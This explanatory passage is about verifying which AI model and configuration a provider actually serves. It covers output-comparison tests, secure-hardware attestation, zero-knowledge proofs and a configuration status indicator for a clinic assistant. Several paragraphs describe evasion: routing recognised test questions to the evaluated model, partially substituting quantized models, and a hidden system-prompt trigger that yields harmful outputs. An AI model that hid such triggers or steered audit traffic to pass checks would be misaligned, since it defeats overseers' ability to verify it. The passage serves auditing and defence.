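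Suppose the reference copy replies "Drink water before bed" and "Drink water before noon", while the API replies "Drink tea before noon" and "Drink tea after noon". The two reference replies have the same word in three positions, and so do the two API replies. The four pairs of one reference reply and one API reply match in 2, 1, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 2. The difference is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

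To find out whether 2 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates. The other two ways to split these four replies into pairs both give −1. The original split gives the largest value, but with only three possible splits, this would happen by chance one time in three, so a real test needs far more replies.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or a hidden watermark in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's, produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI.

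A flagged endpoint differs from the reference but is not necessarily worse or less safe. Perplexity's replies seemed less varied than the reference replies, which a change in sampling settings could explain.

Cai and colleagues had less success when a provider might be trying to avoid detection. They simulated a host that answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit copy of the model and the rest with the original. The test detected this about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest host. On smaller models it rarely detected even a complete switch to 8 bits, although Gao and colleagues had found that it detected that change well. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from originals by their text were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

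Log probabilities, the scores used to choose each token, are much more sensitive to changes in the weights. But they also vary somewhat with hardware and software, and checking them requires a reference copy of the model. Four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not return log probabilities.

Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, but a tester can compare the deployed system's replies with those from the official API, or from the same API at an earlier date. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares official replies with those of unofficial resellers. Endpoints that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official ones on maths and science questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from ten families and estimates the share of requests a reseller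 has diverted to another model.

The clinic could save 250 replies in June and compare them with new replies to the same questions every week. At the usual 5% significance level, 52 weekly tests of an unchanged system would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent. At the 1% level, which Gao and colleagues used for commercial endpoints, the chance would still be 41%. An alarm would therefore be a reason to rerun the clinic's safety tests, but it wouldn't prove that the provider broke its promise.

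A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the evaluated model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some questions, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping others secret. If the answers to the secret questions change while the answers to the public ones stay the same, the provider may have adapted to the test.

Even secret questions can miss an alteration, and *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) states the limit as a theorem. Let *ε* be the average difference between the original and altered systems' output distributions on the tester's kind of question, from 0 (identical) to 1. After *N* independent questions, any test's chance of flagging the altered system exceeds its chance of flagging the original by at most *Nε*. If an alteration affects one clinic conversation in 10,000, a test of 300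 conversations is at most 3 percentage points more likely to flag the altered system than the original. If the alteration never affects the kind of conversation the tester tries, more conversations of that kind won't help detect it.

The researchers built such a case by hiding an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a user's message contained a trigger. On ordinary tasks, the altered systems made the same decisions as the originals at least 96.6% of the time. When the trigger was present, 48% to 100% of outputs were harmful, depending on the model. Hashing the prompt revealed the change immediately.

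### Attestation in secure hardware

*Attestation* is a cryptographic proof, usually rooted in hardware, of which software and data produced an output. It relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

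1. The hardware hashes the software and settings as it loads them. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The person checking sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number.
4. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement matches the approved software.

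Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that a Blackwell GPU produces its own attestation report and that the hardware encrypts data travelling between processors.

The measured software can then hash the weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software does this once at start-up, then signs each output together with the hashes of the model and the input. Outsiders don't know which hash to expect for a closed model, but they can still confirm that a model name always comes with the same hash, as Cai and colleagues point out. This would give a hosted model an identifier similar to a commit hash without revealing its weights.

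Secure hardware slows a model only modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100, total throughput fell by 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. In *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues attested evaluations, fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions on similar hardware, with less than 11% overhead for common operations.

Attestation can also link a test result to the model that later answers users. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an auditor loads test code and questions into a TEE and the provider loads its model. Neither side sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test, signs the score together with the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes them in a public log. When a user later sends a question, a TEE loads the model and checks its hash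 against the log. If the hash matches, the TEE returns the reply with a signed link to the score. Otherwise, it stops.

Their prototype ran three benchmarks on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 without it and $0.12 on a GPU. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the TEE roughly doubled it again. The researchers expect secure GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times.

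The design also allows a provider to test a 4-bit copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. The attestation does not prove that the two behave alike. Their rates of toxic output were similar in the prototype (2.4% and 2.6%), but Kadadekar found 4-bit copies that refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals, so a safety claim about the full model needs a test of that model.

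Attestation moves trust from the AI provider to the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from trusted execution environments, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through timing or power use from their guarantees. Excluding physical attacks matters here because a provider that owns its machines can open them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern AI systems in use and rates none of them adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

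Working deployments of attestation exist, but mostly on a small scale. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an inference service whose attestation covers the virtual machine, software packages, start-up commands and attached storage. The model server starts only after the GPU passes its own check. Anthropic published a technical report on confidential inference in June 2025. But Ansari found that the major vendors' APIs don't give customers attestations of what ran, and classed this among mechanisms that need roughly two to three more years of integration work. The clinic therefore probably can't buy attestation from its provider today.

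### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the numbers in it. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a sealed fingerprint of its weights, hidden prompt and sampling rule. After a reply, it produces a proof that a calculation using those committed values and the user's request leads to that reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting a chip maker.

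Producing the proof is the hard part. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that the most efficient earlier system for language models takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process a prompt. The proofs from such systems also cover a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which can differ from what the provider's servers run.

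Song reduces the work of verification by checking a random sample of the calculation as the servers performed it. If a share *σ* of the calculation is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss the errors is (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. With half the calculation wrong and 105 checks, that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a provider tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a lucky sample, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. The method needs three such samples, or 315 checks.

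Generating a proof for one response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU, even in a lighter setting with 153 checks. The largest commercial models are far bigger. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second.

The tolerance is a bigger concern for safety because, at the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. That may be strict enough to catch a provider that saves money with a cheaper model, which is Song's main target. But a single token at the start of a reply can determine whether the model refuses or complies. The first version also leaves out external classifiers, so it would not show whether the provider's safety filters were running.

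### What a proof about the weights leaves out

If the clinic's provider could prove that the weights were exactly those of the June snapshot, the proof would cover only the weights. It would still be valid if the clinic's developer deleted the date-of-birth rule from the prompt, a receptionist uploaded bad advice, or the calendar tool gained access to medical records. The prompt, uploaded files and tool permissions therefore need their own measurements.

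Su and colleagues tested methods for detecting changes to an AI system. They used small systems with six components: the model, system prompt, tools, retrieval source, supporting software, and the code that edits replies before they reach the user. They changed one component at a time. On average, checks of the replies accepted 89% to 94% of those from the altered systems and 98% to almost 100% of those from the originals. A fingerprinting method identified the right model out of three 77% of the time, but it couldn't detect changes to the other five components.

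Comparing hashes of all six components caught every one of these changes but missed changes to anything outside those six. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 altered a third of the outputs in one experiment, and inserting an instruction through the chat template altered 78%, yet all the hashes still matched. A harmless rewording of the prompt failed the check even though it changed no decisions. Matching hashes therefore show only that the six components are the same, and someone should check whether a mismatch matters.

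Measuring one part of a system can be useful even if the rest stays private. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a Telegram bot that can prove a particular safety filter ran on a reply. The filter and the code around it run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a report containing the filter's measurement and a hash of the reply. The bot's own prompt stays secret. In simulated attacks, the check detected every altered filter, report and reply. The TEE made the filters and replies 25% to 38% slower.

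The proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter may still miss unsafe content. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one of the filters recognised only 54% of it. A dishonest developer could also study the published filter and write a hidden prompt that gets around it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

Other systems record what passes between a customer and a provider. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway that handled 30 live requests to a model named "gpt-5.5". The gateway can show that an intermediary forwarded a request under that name, but not what OpenAI ran in response. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for signing API replies and states that the scheme does not prove which weights or hardware produced a reply, or that the provider used no hidden prompts or retrieval.

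### A status indicator for AI systems

Patel proposes that certified products offer a single command that shows whether the product is currently in its evaluated configuration, modeled on the approved-mode indicators in cryptographic modules.

Such a command would help administrators who never read the Common Criteria supplement, since the device could check the settings for them. It would also reveal gradual drift and let buyers check a product after they install it. Patel considers it the most valuable change a product team could make, and sees no technical reason why a network device couldn't have one. Vendors would have to publish the evaluated configuration in a form that the command can read and compare against, instead of as prose in a manual.

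The clinic's harness could have a similar command. It would read the June configuration statement, inspect the running assistant and list the differences. Suppose a receptionist edited a preparation sheet on Monday 3 August, and a developer loosened the output filter the next day. On Wednesday the command might show this:

| Part | Tested in June | Running now | Source of the current value | Status |
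|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | example-model-2026-02-10 | example-model-2026-02-10 | Provider's reply | Same name |
| Weights and serving software | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| System prompt, as sent | 7c1e…90b4 | 7c1e…90b4 | Hash of the request | Match |
| Documents | e05b…1f7d | 41ac…d208 | Hash of the store | Changed 3 August |
| Tools and permissions | Annex B; all bookings | Annex B; all bookings | Request and access list | Match |
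| Sampling settings | 0.5, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.95 | Request | Match |
| Harness | a41f9d2 | a41f9d2 | Git | Match |
| Output filter | Version 3, sensitivity 0.80 | Version 3, sensitivity 0.60 | Filter's settings | Changed 4 August |
| Provider's safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |

The overall result should be "not the tested configuration". If the clinic reversed both changes, the result should become "no known differences, two parts unknown", because treating unknown parts as matches would hide the provider's changes. The command should hash the prompt that the harness sends, not the developer's prompt file, because other code can add instructions, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

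A strict indicator would show a warning after every corrected spelling mistake, and staff would soon ignore the warnings. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a form of attestation that avoids this by comparing a measurement with a list of acceptable values from a trusted authority. The clinic's tester could keep such a list and add the hash of a new document collection once the assistant had passed the agreed 60 test conversations. The indicator would then show a warning only for changes that had not passed this test.

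The harness could save the same information with each conversation. If a patient complained in October about advice from August, the clinic could look up which documents and filter settings the system was using at the time.

Patients and regulators would still have to trust the clinic, since a developer who can loosen the filter can probably also edit the command that reports on it. Running the harness in secure hardware would make tampering much harder to hide. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for their secure server, compared with about a cent for an ordinary one. Over a year, that is roughly $1,700 instead of $90. A small clinic is unlikely to pay the difference unless an insurer or regulator asks for proof.
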